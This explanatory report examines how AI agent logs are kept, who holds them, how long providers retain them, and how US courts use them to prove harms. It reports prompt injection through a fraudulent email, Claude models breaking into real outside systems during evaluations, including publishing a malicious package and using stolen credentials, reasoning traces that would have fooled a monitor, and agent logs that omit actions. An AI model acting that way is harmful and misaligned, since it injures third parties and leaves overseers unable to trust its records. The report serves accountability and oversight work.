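# Log retention and accountability for harms caused by AI agents

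## What AI agent logs contain, who holds them and how long they last

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. The software around an agent usually keeps an activity log, which records what the agent received, produced and did, along with any approvals people gave. This log is often the only evidence of why an agent acted as it did, and the company that holds it commonly deletes it after about 30 days.

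Lawyers and records managers argued about deletion schedules, mostly for email, long before AI. Agents make the issue more pressing because they act outside the conversation, where mistakes are harder to notice. A chatbot's wrong answer appears in front of the person who asked for it, but an agent's payment to the wrong account or small change to a customer record may go unnoticed for months. By the time somebody traces the loss back to the agent, the log may be gone. This raises the questions of whether the injured person can still prove a claim and whether short deletion schedules destroy evidence that courts and regulators need. Courts have so far dealt almost entirely with the logs of chat products, so much of what can be said about agents relies on analogy.

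Here, the provider is the company that runs the underlying AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work. The retention period is how long a log is kept before routine deletion, and the default window is the retention period that applies when nobody changes the settings.

### The records that one task leaves

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, generates text and cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. It writes a request for an action, and an ordinary program called the agent runtime carries out the request and returns the result. Most of the log comes from these exchanges.

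Suppose the bookkeeper of a small building firm tells an agent to pay the invoices that arrived this week. One of them, sent by a fraudster posing as the firm's timber supplier, gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record, asks for approval and pays. Four months later the real supplier calls to ask where its money is.

Before the model produces anything, the runtime assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Pirch and colleagues write this assembly as a function, f(I, M, T, S, C), of the agent's identity (its name, its manner and its owner's preferences), the relevant entries from its long-term memory, its tools, the descriptions of its skills, and the context of the current session. The runtime builds the prompt afresh for every event, so a firm that keeps only its template cannot show later what the agent's instructions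 were at the time, for example whether an outdated memory entry marked emails from a timber supplier as safe.

The runtime then adds the user prompt, which is the bookkeeper's own words, bringing the message list to two entries. It sends the whole list to the model and appends the model's output. If the output is a tool call, meaning a structured request such as a mailbox search, the runtime executes it, appends the result, and sends the longer list to the model again. This repeats until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

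Here the mailbox search retrieves the fraudulent email, and the retrieved content is a separate record. Besides false bank details, it may contain a prompt injection. Attackers plant this text in emails and web pages so that it reads as an instruction to the agent.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, might contain a line noting that a supplier's bank details differ from those on file and concluding that the supplier has changed banks. Next come the tool calls that cause the harm, one to overwrite the supplier's record and one to make the payment, along with the accounting program's reply to each. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers also keep the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction. Here that would include the old bank details, which the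 agent's own log would contain only if the agent had looked them up.

Logs may also record approvals. ChatGPT can operate a remote "cloud browser" for the user, which stops for confirmation before payments and other commitments that are hard to reverse, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. When OpenAI's own staff run the coding agent Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, 2026). An optional mode also sends requests to a second AI agent, which can approve low-risk actions, and even high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Because "approved" in a log might refer to any of these, a useful log has to show whether a person reviewed the specific action, a person had approved that type of action earlier in the session, or another model approved it.

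Finally, the agent reports that it has paid the invoices. The message list contains everything up to this point, but the bookkeeper may see only one sentence. Pirch and colleagues note that the channel and the settings determine how much of the list the user can see.

Ezell and colleagues define the activity log more broadly than the message list, to cover the inputs and outputs of every component: the main model, any second model that checks the first, and the scaffolding, which is the code that formats prompts, filters content and passes requests to tools. They want metadata recorded alongside these, including timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location, and an identifier for the model or component. They also list information outside the log that an investigator would need to rerun the task, such as the exact model version, random settings, change logs and the version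 of each tool. Without the model version, the investigator could end up testing a different agent.

### Who holds the pieces

For a while, the provider has the fullest copy of the conversation. An agent usually reaches its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and each turn of the loop sends all the messages so far. The provider therefore receives the instructions and the emails, and generates the reasoning and the tool calls. It cannot see what happened at the bank after the accounting program replied, or anything the runtime did without calling the model.

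Even this copy may be held by a cloud company if the deployer buys access through one. For example, where Anthropic requires data retention for its newest models, Amazon Web Services holds the data of customers who use Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud holds the data of customers who use its Agent Platform. Anthropic holds the data of customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, which is a separate product from Bedrock.

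The deployer can choose to record a great deal. Codex can export its events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending logs to a monitoring system. The export covers user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that the agent's policy allowed or blocked. These records are useful because, according to OpenAI's 2026 account, ordinary security logs mostly show that a process started or a file changed, and the security team has to guess why. In the invoice case, an ordinary log would show that the supplier's record changed at a certain minute, but would not connect the change with an email.

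But someone has to set this up. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that some tools delete data quickly, some overwrite it as users iterate, and some preserve it only in audit logs that a customer must configure. Built-in exports can also leave out more than their names suggest. OpenAI's compliance export for business customers included conversations with ChatGPT agent, a browser-using product that OpenAI has since discontinued. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the export left out the individual actions, the app requests and the chain of thought. An employer that relied on it would have had the bookkeeper's request and the agent's reply, but not the steps in between. The current export for Codex includes prompts and responses but leaves out all use through API keys, according to OpenAI's *Governance*, the guide for enterprise administrators.

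Some of the best records are stored on ordinary laptops. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the command-line version of Codex writes one file per session, containing every prompt, response, tool call and approval decision, each with a timestamp. *AI Agent CLI Session Files Analysis* (lin-guanguo, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI do the same, and that Gemini CLI puts its files in a folder named "tmp". By contrast, the ChatGPT app for Mac keeps chats in the user's online account and may store only some data, such as chat titles, on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*.

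These session files are plain text. Anyone who can use the machine can normally edit or delete them, and so can any program with permission to write there, which may include the agent. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agents that people run on their own computers and found that all four enforced file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming messages. An attacker who subverts the message processing may therefore be able to subvert the file access controls too.

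The same agents keep their identity in plain-text Markdown files, which owners and agents revise over time. Unless somebody keeps old versions, the instructions from the day of the payment are lost. By the time the supplier rings, the firm's agent could have the same name but quite different instructions.

Tool vendors hold another part of the record. Many agents connect to outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which are small programs that let a model use a service's functions. OpenAI's documentation for API customers describes these servers as third parties whose own retention policies apply to the data an agent sends them. The accounting program in the example would have its own log and deletion schedule, and the building firm may never have read either.

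The bank has a record of the payment, the mail host has the original email, and the real supplier has only an unpaid invoice. Some moments go unrecorded for good reasons. When a user took over the browser in ChatGPT agent to type a password, the system stopped taking screenshots. The newer cloud browser sends sign-in details straight to the remote machine, out of the model's view, and stays signed in for later tasks. This protects the user's password, but a website may then log every click under the user's name, even when the agent clicked. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

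No single party has the whole chain of records, because each one records only the part that passes through its own systems. Joining the parts requires a shared identifier or at least reliable clocks. When a customer reports a problem to OpenAI and includes the conversation ID, OpenAI can find the matching logs. A bank's payment reference doesn't identify the agent's session unless the runtime recorded it with the session number. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report by more than 100 contributors on AI safety research, describes responsibility for managing agent risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and the evidence is spread in much the same way.

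Outsiders see the least of an agent's logs. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the intermediate prompts and reasoning traces that would explain why the assistant complied.

### How long the default windows last

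An ordinary saved ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The 30-day deletion period that people often cite starts only then. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the same arrangement for the consumer versions of Claude. The user therefore controls how long the record lasts, and may later be the claimant, the defendant or a witness.

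When software calls a model through an API, the retention period starts when the data arrives. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in the abuse monitoring logs it uses to detect misuse. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gives up to 30 days for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most agents that companies build for themselves call their models through an API, so these stricter limits usually apply to them.

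These figures are maximums, given as "up to" or "within" a period, so they don't require the provider to keep anything for any length of time. Anthropic's technical documentation, *API and data retention*, goes further than its policy page and states that conversation content "is not retained by default". This is consistent with the policy page only if "within 30 days" can mean almost immediately. However, since June 2026 Anthropic has designated its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Covered Models, and it keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days.

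OpenAI's API also stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work. According to its November 2026 documentation, the Responses interface, through which many developers build agents, keeps this data for 30 days by default. The separate agents and conversations interfaces keep it until the customer deletes it. The temporary containers in which agents run code lose their contents when they expire. The same agent may therefore leave a lasting record of what it wrote in the conversation but a very short-lived one of the files it worked on.

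OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers keep chats indefinitely or for a fixed period, and its entry in the Slack app directory lists 90 days as the minimum. OpenAI stores audit records separately, in compliance logs that it keeps for 30 days, and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. A company that doesn't download them could therefore have years of chats but only one month of audit records.

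Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting, according to keyboardmonkey's online guide.

| Setting | Company and product | Default window | Main exceptions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Security or legal need; chats already stripped of identity | Nov 2026 |
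| Saved consumer chat | Anthropic, Claude | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; 2 years if flagged | Undated |
| Temporary chat | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Up to 30 days | Becomes an ordinary chat if the user saves it | Nov 2026 |
| Incognito chat, business plans | Anthropic, Claude | Up to 30 days | Longer if flagged | Undated |
| API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; application state varies by feature | Law; protection of the service or third parties | Nov 2026 |
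| API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Policy enforcement; law; separate agreement | Undated |
| API | Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (Microsoft Q&A) | Up to 30 days | None stored for customers with approval for modified monitoring | Feb 2025 |
| Covered Models through a cloud platform | Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock, running Claude (Anthropic) | At least 30 days, in the platform's own cloud | Safety investigation; law; exemptions since September | June 2026 |
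| Enterprise workspace | OpenAI, ChatGPT | The administrator's choice, including indefinite | Compliance logs: 30 days | 2026 |
| Coding agent, local file | Anthropic, Claude Code (keyboardmonkey) | 30 days | The user can change it | Apr 2026 |
| Coding agent, local file | Google, Gemini CLI (lin-guanguo) | A session file in a "tmp" folder on the user's disk | The user can delete it | Dec 2025 |
| Coding agent, enterprise audit log | OpenAI, Codex | Up to 30 days | Leaves out use through API keys | Undated |
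| Browser agent | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (discontinued) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days, screenshots included | Legal and security access | 2026 |
| Browser agent | OpenAI, cloud browser | Follows the account's data controls; no period of its own | The user can clear cookies separately | Nov 2026 |

Anthropic makes an exception to its normal deletion schedule when its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy. It may then keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. These systems look for misuse by the user, such as attempted fraud, so they probably wouldn't flag a routine request to pay this week's invoices. If the agent made a mistake while carrying out that request, Anthropic would probably delete the log on the normal schedule.

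Permission to train on a chat does not help much either, because the copy that Anthropic may then keep for up to five years is de-identified and so hard to tie to a particular customer or payment. If the bookkeeper had pressed the thumbs-down button, however, Anthropic would keep the data from that submission for five years.

All of these companies list legal obligation as an exception to their default retention periods. Such an obligation overrode a default in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT output logs.

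Ezell and colleagues accept a short initial retention period, given storage costs and privacy, as long as developers extend it when an investigation needs more time. They would keep logs longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as those that help with financial decisions or have access to accounts that can make purchases. The building firm's agent fits that description, but none of the defaults in the table depends on what the agent was doing.

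### Zero data retention

Some business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and then to ensure that their own users follow the usage policies. The arrangement covers only certain features and excludes the agents interface, which may still store application state for these customers. If a scan finds possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for review regardless. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw particular models from the arrangement for particular customers, after written notice, and to retain content that its classifiers flag.

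Even when a provider retains no data, many records can remain elsewhere. Claude Code still writes transcripts to the local disk, and tool vendors follow their own retention policies. An employer's zero-retention plan with Anthropic also does not cover sessions that a developer runs through a personal account, so the firm could wrongly believe that Anthropic has no record of them.

Retention terms changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic at first required at least 30 days' retention for its Covered Models, arguing that sophisticated misuse shows up only across many requests, sessions and accounts, and that some cases involved stolen customer credentials. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In August OpenAI began testing Private Safety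 Processing, which would look for patterns of misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention while it prepared its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Both new systems put the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. Under Anthropic's design, this can be the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. This clearly improves privacy but creates a problem for accountability. When an agent causes harm, the customer that deployed it is a likely defendant and would also control the fullest surviving record. The provider, which has less reason to shield that customer, would have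 little evidence to contribute.

### How a US civil claim runs

A person seeking compensation in a US federal court begins by filing a complaint, which must allege who did what and why they are legally liable, with enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the complaint survives the defendant's early objections, the case moves into discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. Each side can demand documents from the other, question witnesses under oath, and subpoena records from people outside the suit. The claimant bears the burden of proof, which in most civil cases means showing that the facts are more likely true than not. The claimant must also file within the limitation period, which typically lasts years and often starts only when the injured person discovers the harm.

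The timber supplier or the building firm normally has to allege what the agent did before it has any right to see the provider's records.

A party to a lawsuit can demand logs in discovery under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers electronically stored information, including data "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained". Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that no federal rule distinguishes data written by a person from data generated in an exchange with an AI system. The 2025 order against OpenAI concerned chat logs, but nothing in the wording of Rule 34 suggests a different result for an agent's tool calls or approval records.

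A party need only produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Control covers documents that the party has a legal right, or in some courts the practical ability, to obtain. If the building firm's contract lets it export its usage data from the provider, a court may well treat the provider's copy as the firm's to produce. But OpenAI built and owned the system in its case, and McGuireWoods' lawyers think a court might see a company that only licenses a tool as more distant from the data inside it. They also advise companies to find out which employees use free consumer accounts for work, because a court may expect those logs too, and the employer may have no way to open them.

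## What a log can prove, and what can stand in for a missing one

Suppose the building firm obtains the full log for the day its agent paid the fraudster and sues the company that sold it the agent. The firm will usually have to show that an agent made the payment, which agent it was, whose instruction it was following, what went wrong, and that this failure caused the loss. Different log entries are relevant to each point.

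| What the claimant must show | Entry in the activity log | What may survive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted, not a person | The tool call, with its time and session identifier | The accounting program's history, which may show only the bookkeeper's username |
| Which agent | Identifiers for the model and its version; the system prompt | The seller's invoices; the provider's usage records |
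| Whose instruction | The user prompt, the retrieved email and the approvals | The bookkeeper's memory; the mail host's copy of the email |
| What failed | The reasoning trace and the tool results | Very little; perhaps a rerun |
| The failure caused the loss | The order of events, and what the approval request displayed | Bank records; the real supplier's correspondence |

Causation is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the bookkeeper had paid the invoices by hand, the same email might still have worked. A log can't settle that, but it can narrow the argument by showing what the bookkeeper saw. If the approval request displayed only the supplier's name and an amount, the bookkeeper had no chance to notice that the account number had changed. If it displayed the old and new numbers side by side, the seller will argue that a person saw the change and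 accepted it.

### Matching failures to records

Ezell and colleagues approach the question of what failed with a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
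- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with excessive permissions or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may miss an input, misjudge what the input means, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

In the invoice case, the fraudster's email is a contextual factor. If the scaffolding passed the email to the model without any check, that is a system factor. If the agent saw both account numbers and concluded that the supplier had changed banks, it made an error of understanding. All three causes can be present at once, and different causes tend to implicate different defendants, such as whoever wrote flawed scaffolding or whoever granted an overly broad permission.

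System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors also need different evidence. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs help to test for system factors. User prompts, retrieved content and information about the tools help to test for contextual factors. Within the activity log, only the reasoning traces, the model's outputs and actions, and the metadata help to test for cognitive errors. A firm that has the email and the bank record but no reasoning trace can therefore show that a fraudster misled its agent, but will struggle to show whether the agent overlooked the new account number or noticed it and explained it away. In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues also lacked a reasoning trace, so they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them and complied anyway.

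Some claims don't depend on why the model acted as it did. If the seller's contract promised that the agent would never change bank details without a person's approval, a log that shows the change but no approval is strong evidence of a breach.

### What Anthropic's transcripts settled

The best public example of investigators working from agent logs is Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, 2026 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

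The transcripts showed that an agent was responsible, and which one, before the victims knew anything had happened. They also let Anthropic trace how the agent's actions led to harm. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

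Anthropic had the transcripts, but its July search still missed an incident. According to its September 2026 alignment assessment, the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found no further incidents of similar severity. An outside claimant could hardly have run such a search.

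It was much harder to establish why the models acted as they did. The prompts had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and their reasoning traces repeatedly said the same. In July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

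A reasoning trace is good evidence of the text a model produced before acting, but weaker evidence of why it acted. This matters in litigation because the trace may contain a convenient excuse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded one of the company's automated monitors that no real harm was occurring.

### Why a rerun is weak evidence

If the log is gone, giving the agent the same task again and watching what it does can be badly misleading. Anthropic's experiments showed this even with the original transcripts to work from.

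Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. In the July incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When researchers restarted it from points in the saved transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Someone who had lost the log and relied on a single rerun would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about what happened.

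Providers also retire models, and their replacements may behave differently. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A claimant who could test only the newer models would underestimate how often the older one took such actions.

The agent's surroundings also change. The fraudster's website may have disappeared, and the accounting program may have been updated three times. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. This would preserve manuals but not the contents of a mailbox.

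A rerun also depends on the context, meaning everything in the message list when the model acted. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the same reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40% of the time. If moving one message can change the model's behavior that much, a rerun from the bookkeeper's recollection of the request is a poor reconstruction. A serious rerun needs the message list, and that means it needs the log.

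If an agent changed a supplier's bank details in, say, 300 of 1,000 reruns with similar emails, that would support a claim that the product was unsafe in general, but it would not show what the agent did on the day of the payment.

The firm also can't rely on asking the agent what happened. A model has no memory of an earlier session unless the software saved a record and supplies it. Even with the transcript, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about what it was doing. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note.

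### Records that other people keep

Records from the bank, the mail host and the real supplier are often more useful than rerunning the agent. They can't show why the agent treated the email as genuine, but they come from parties with no obvious reason to protect the agent's seller.

For coding agents, the closest substitute for a missing log is version-control history, the record of successive changes to a program. It preserves the exact text of each saved change and often lasts as long as the project. However, Git, the most widely used version-control program, takes the author's name from a setting that anyone using the machine can change, so an agent's work may carry a developer's name. The history also omits anything never saved as a change, such as a command that wiped a database.

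Witnesses can fill some of the gaps. The bookkeeper may remember asking for the invoices to be paid and clicking "approve", but that memory may be vague four months later, and the bookkeeper never saw the steps in between. A witness whose job depends on who made the mistake is also easy to challenge in cross-examination.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. Even then, some claims remain undecidable because a necessary record is missing.

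The worked example, which Zhao invented for teaching, concerns a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The firm's policy is a little narrower. Before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must have approved a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the file. Three systems keep records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery. Zhao then varies the evidence about the emails sent in March:

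- **Only the agent's settings survive.** They show that the agent could email any address and that the firm had configured an approval step. They cannot show what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.
- **All three records agree about one email.** The server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and file. That email complied, though the claim about the whole month still depends on the others.
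- **A user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant.** The email broke the policy, and this one exception is enough to disprove the claim for the month.
- **The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour.** The email is undecidable. Somebody may have approved it, and Zhao would treat reporting a violation as an error.
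- **The gateway shows four emails, but the agent's log contains three.** The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account.

The four emails show the difference between integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no event is missing. In Zhao's example, the agent's log has a digital signature and a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit to one entry breaks the chain. The log passes every check but still lacks an email, because the checks can only detect changes to entries that were written.

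Zhao proves that if an agent can leave actions out of its log, nobody who reads only that log can safely conclude that the agent always complied. The proof compares two histories, one in which the agent broke no rule and one in which it also sent a forbidden email and didn't log it. The log is identical in both. Zhao also cites a 2026 experiment in which Dai and colleagues tampered with agent logs by omitting or inventing events. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept caught none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside that software caught all of them.

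The proof assumes that the gateway and the server are accurate and beyond the control of the team running the agent. That assumption may not hold in a lawsuit, since all three logs belong to the defendant.

A civil court also applies a looser standard of proof. Zhao's method gives no verdict while the records are also consistent with the opposite conclusion, whereas a claimant needs only to show that something is more likely than not, and a jury may draw ordinary inferences from a suspicious gap in the records. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof, usually the claimant, loses unless a remedy for lost evidence changes that.

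### Getting a log admitted in a US court

A log can serve as evidence at trial only if the judge admits it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the log must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that party says it is. This usually means testimony from somebody who knows the system, or a description of the process showing that it produces accurate results.

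Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace live testimony. This applies to records generated by an electronic process and to copies of data that an expert has verified, normally by comparing hash values (the same kind of fingerprint that a hash chain uses). The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object.

Unless there is real evidence of tampering, a judge will often admit a plain-text session file that somebody could have edited, and leave the jury to decide how far to trust it. A matching hash shows that the copy is faithful to the original, but not that the original was complete.

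The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true, applies to statements by people. Courts have generally admitted data that a machine generated by itself. The bookkeeper's prompts are a person's words, so a party relying on their truth may need an exception, such as the one for routine business records.

### The California ChatGPT cases

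The largest group of lawsuits built on AI logs concerns what ChatGPT wrote to people, rather than actions it took through tools. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve cases against OpenAI from several California counties. The plaintiffs, who include families of people who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to foster emotional dependence and to affirm whatever users told it. It is already clear that an AI system was involved and who was typing, so the parties mostly dispute causation, and each side wants the chat history as evidence.

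When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Families also cite details from the logs. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias also died, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. A selection of messages could support either side, so completeness matters as much here as it does for Zhao's emails.

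First County Bank is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bank had to begin its case with only some of those conversations. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes a complaint that draws on "conversations posted to social media". Such posts can get a case started, but they contain only what somebody chose to publish. The bank's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the chat logs would later document the pattern in detail.

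Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, and Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue alongside the state case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg reasoned that whether the model caused the mother's death and whether it caused the son's suicide were not necessarily the same question. The same logs may therefore have to support two different causal arguments.

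Even a complete chat history will not prove that the product was defective. Austin (2026), in *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*, summarises an article by Harshita Ganesh, who expects the main dispute to be over OpenAI's internal documents, such as safety evaluations and records of known risks. It can be hard to tie one response to one design flaw. The plaintiffs have the conversation and need evidence of what Ezell and colleagues call system factors, most of which lies outside the log.

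The February order also barred discovery motions, including any over withheld records, until a judge took charge of the coordinated cases. Meanwhile, it required the parties to keep negotiating outstanding discovery issues in good faith. By August that judge was Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

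A court can quickly order a company to give logs to someone who has no access to the account, as a separate San Francisco case shows. A woman suing as Jane Doe feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her request for an emergency order, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asked the court to make OpenAI preserve and hand over his complete chat logs and account activity. She sued on April 9, 2026, and the judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Doe had the advantage of knowing whose logs to request while the danger was still current.

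## Harms discovered after the logs have been deleted

Someone harmed by an agent often doesn't know at first that an agent was involved, or even that there has been any harm. The notice delay is the time between an agent's act and when someone notices the harm and connects it to the agent. Routine deletion is not timed to allow for this delay. The act may do no damage for a while, the damage may then go unnoticed, and whoever notices it may blame something else. The building firm lost its money on the day of the payment, but nobody noticed the loss for four months.

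Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in by its own models at least 182 days after it happened, so a log kept for only six months would already have been deleted.

### Why some harms surface late

The delay between a mistake and its repair is best documented for software flaws, because a program's change history records when each happened. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied more than 5,000 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, in 11 open-source projects. They worked back from each repair to the changes that had probably introduced the flaw. On average, a flaw had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was 758 days for Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, and 3,169 days for the network tool Tcpdump.

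A flaw can remain in a program for years because nothing goes wrong until particular conditions coincide. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, most of them not known to be security flaws. One memory leak lasted 19 years. Running one test in a loop for about 20 minutes reproduced it, but apparently nobody had done that.

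People wrote most of that code, and the evidence on AI-written code covers a much shorter time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems in some 300,000 changes that developers had labelled as the work of AI coding tools. Of the problems introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% were still in the code, about the same share as for newer ones. Most were style problems, and only 4.7% of all the problems concerned security. But a December 2024 change by the coding agent Devin left a web request without a time limit, which was still missing when the researchers checked in 2026.

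Some of these flaws now appear in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 CVEs from March 2026 to AI-generated code, up from six in January.

AI is also helping people find old flaws faster. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the catalogue gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the age of the code is known, people found severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Scanning new code should shorten the delay before people notice flaws that agents write from now on. For flaws that agents wrote in 2024 and 2025, faster discovery may lead to a surge of findings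 after the logs have been deleted.

Customers may also not learn of a flaw until months after a researcher finds it. In the same survey's sample of coordinated disclosures, where the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A customer who first hears of the flaw when the fix comes out has lost roughly another 90 days of logs.

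Biased screening takes time to notice because it shows up only across many decisions. Suppose an employer's agent passes 60% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which doesn't prove bias. US courts often look for a gap of about two standard deviations before treating a difference as more than chance, and a gap of this size would typically reach that level only after about 85 applicants from each group. If ten people from each group apply every month, that takes eight or nine months. By then, a provider that deletes logs after 30 days has records of only the latest month of screening.

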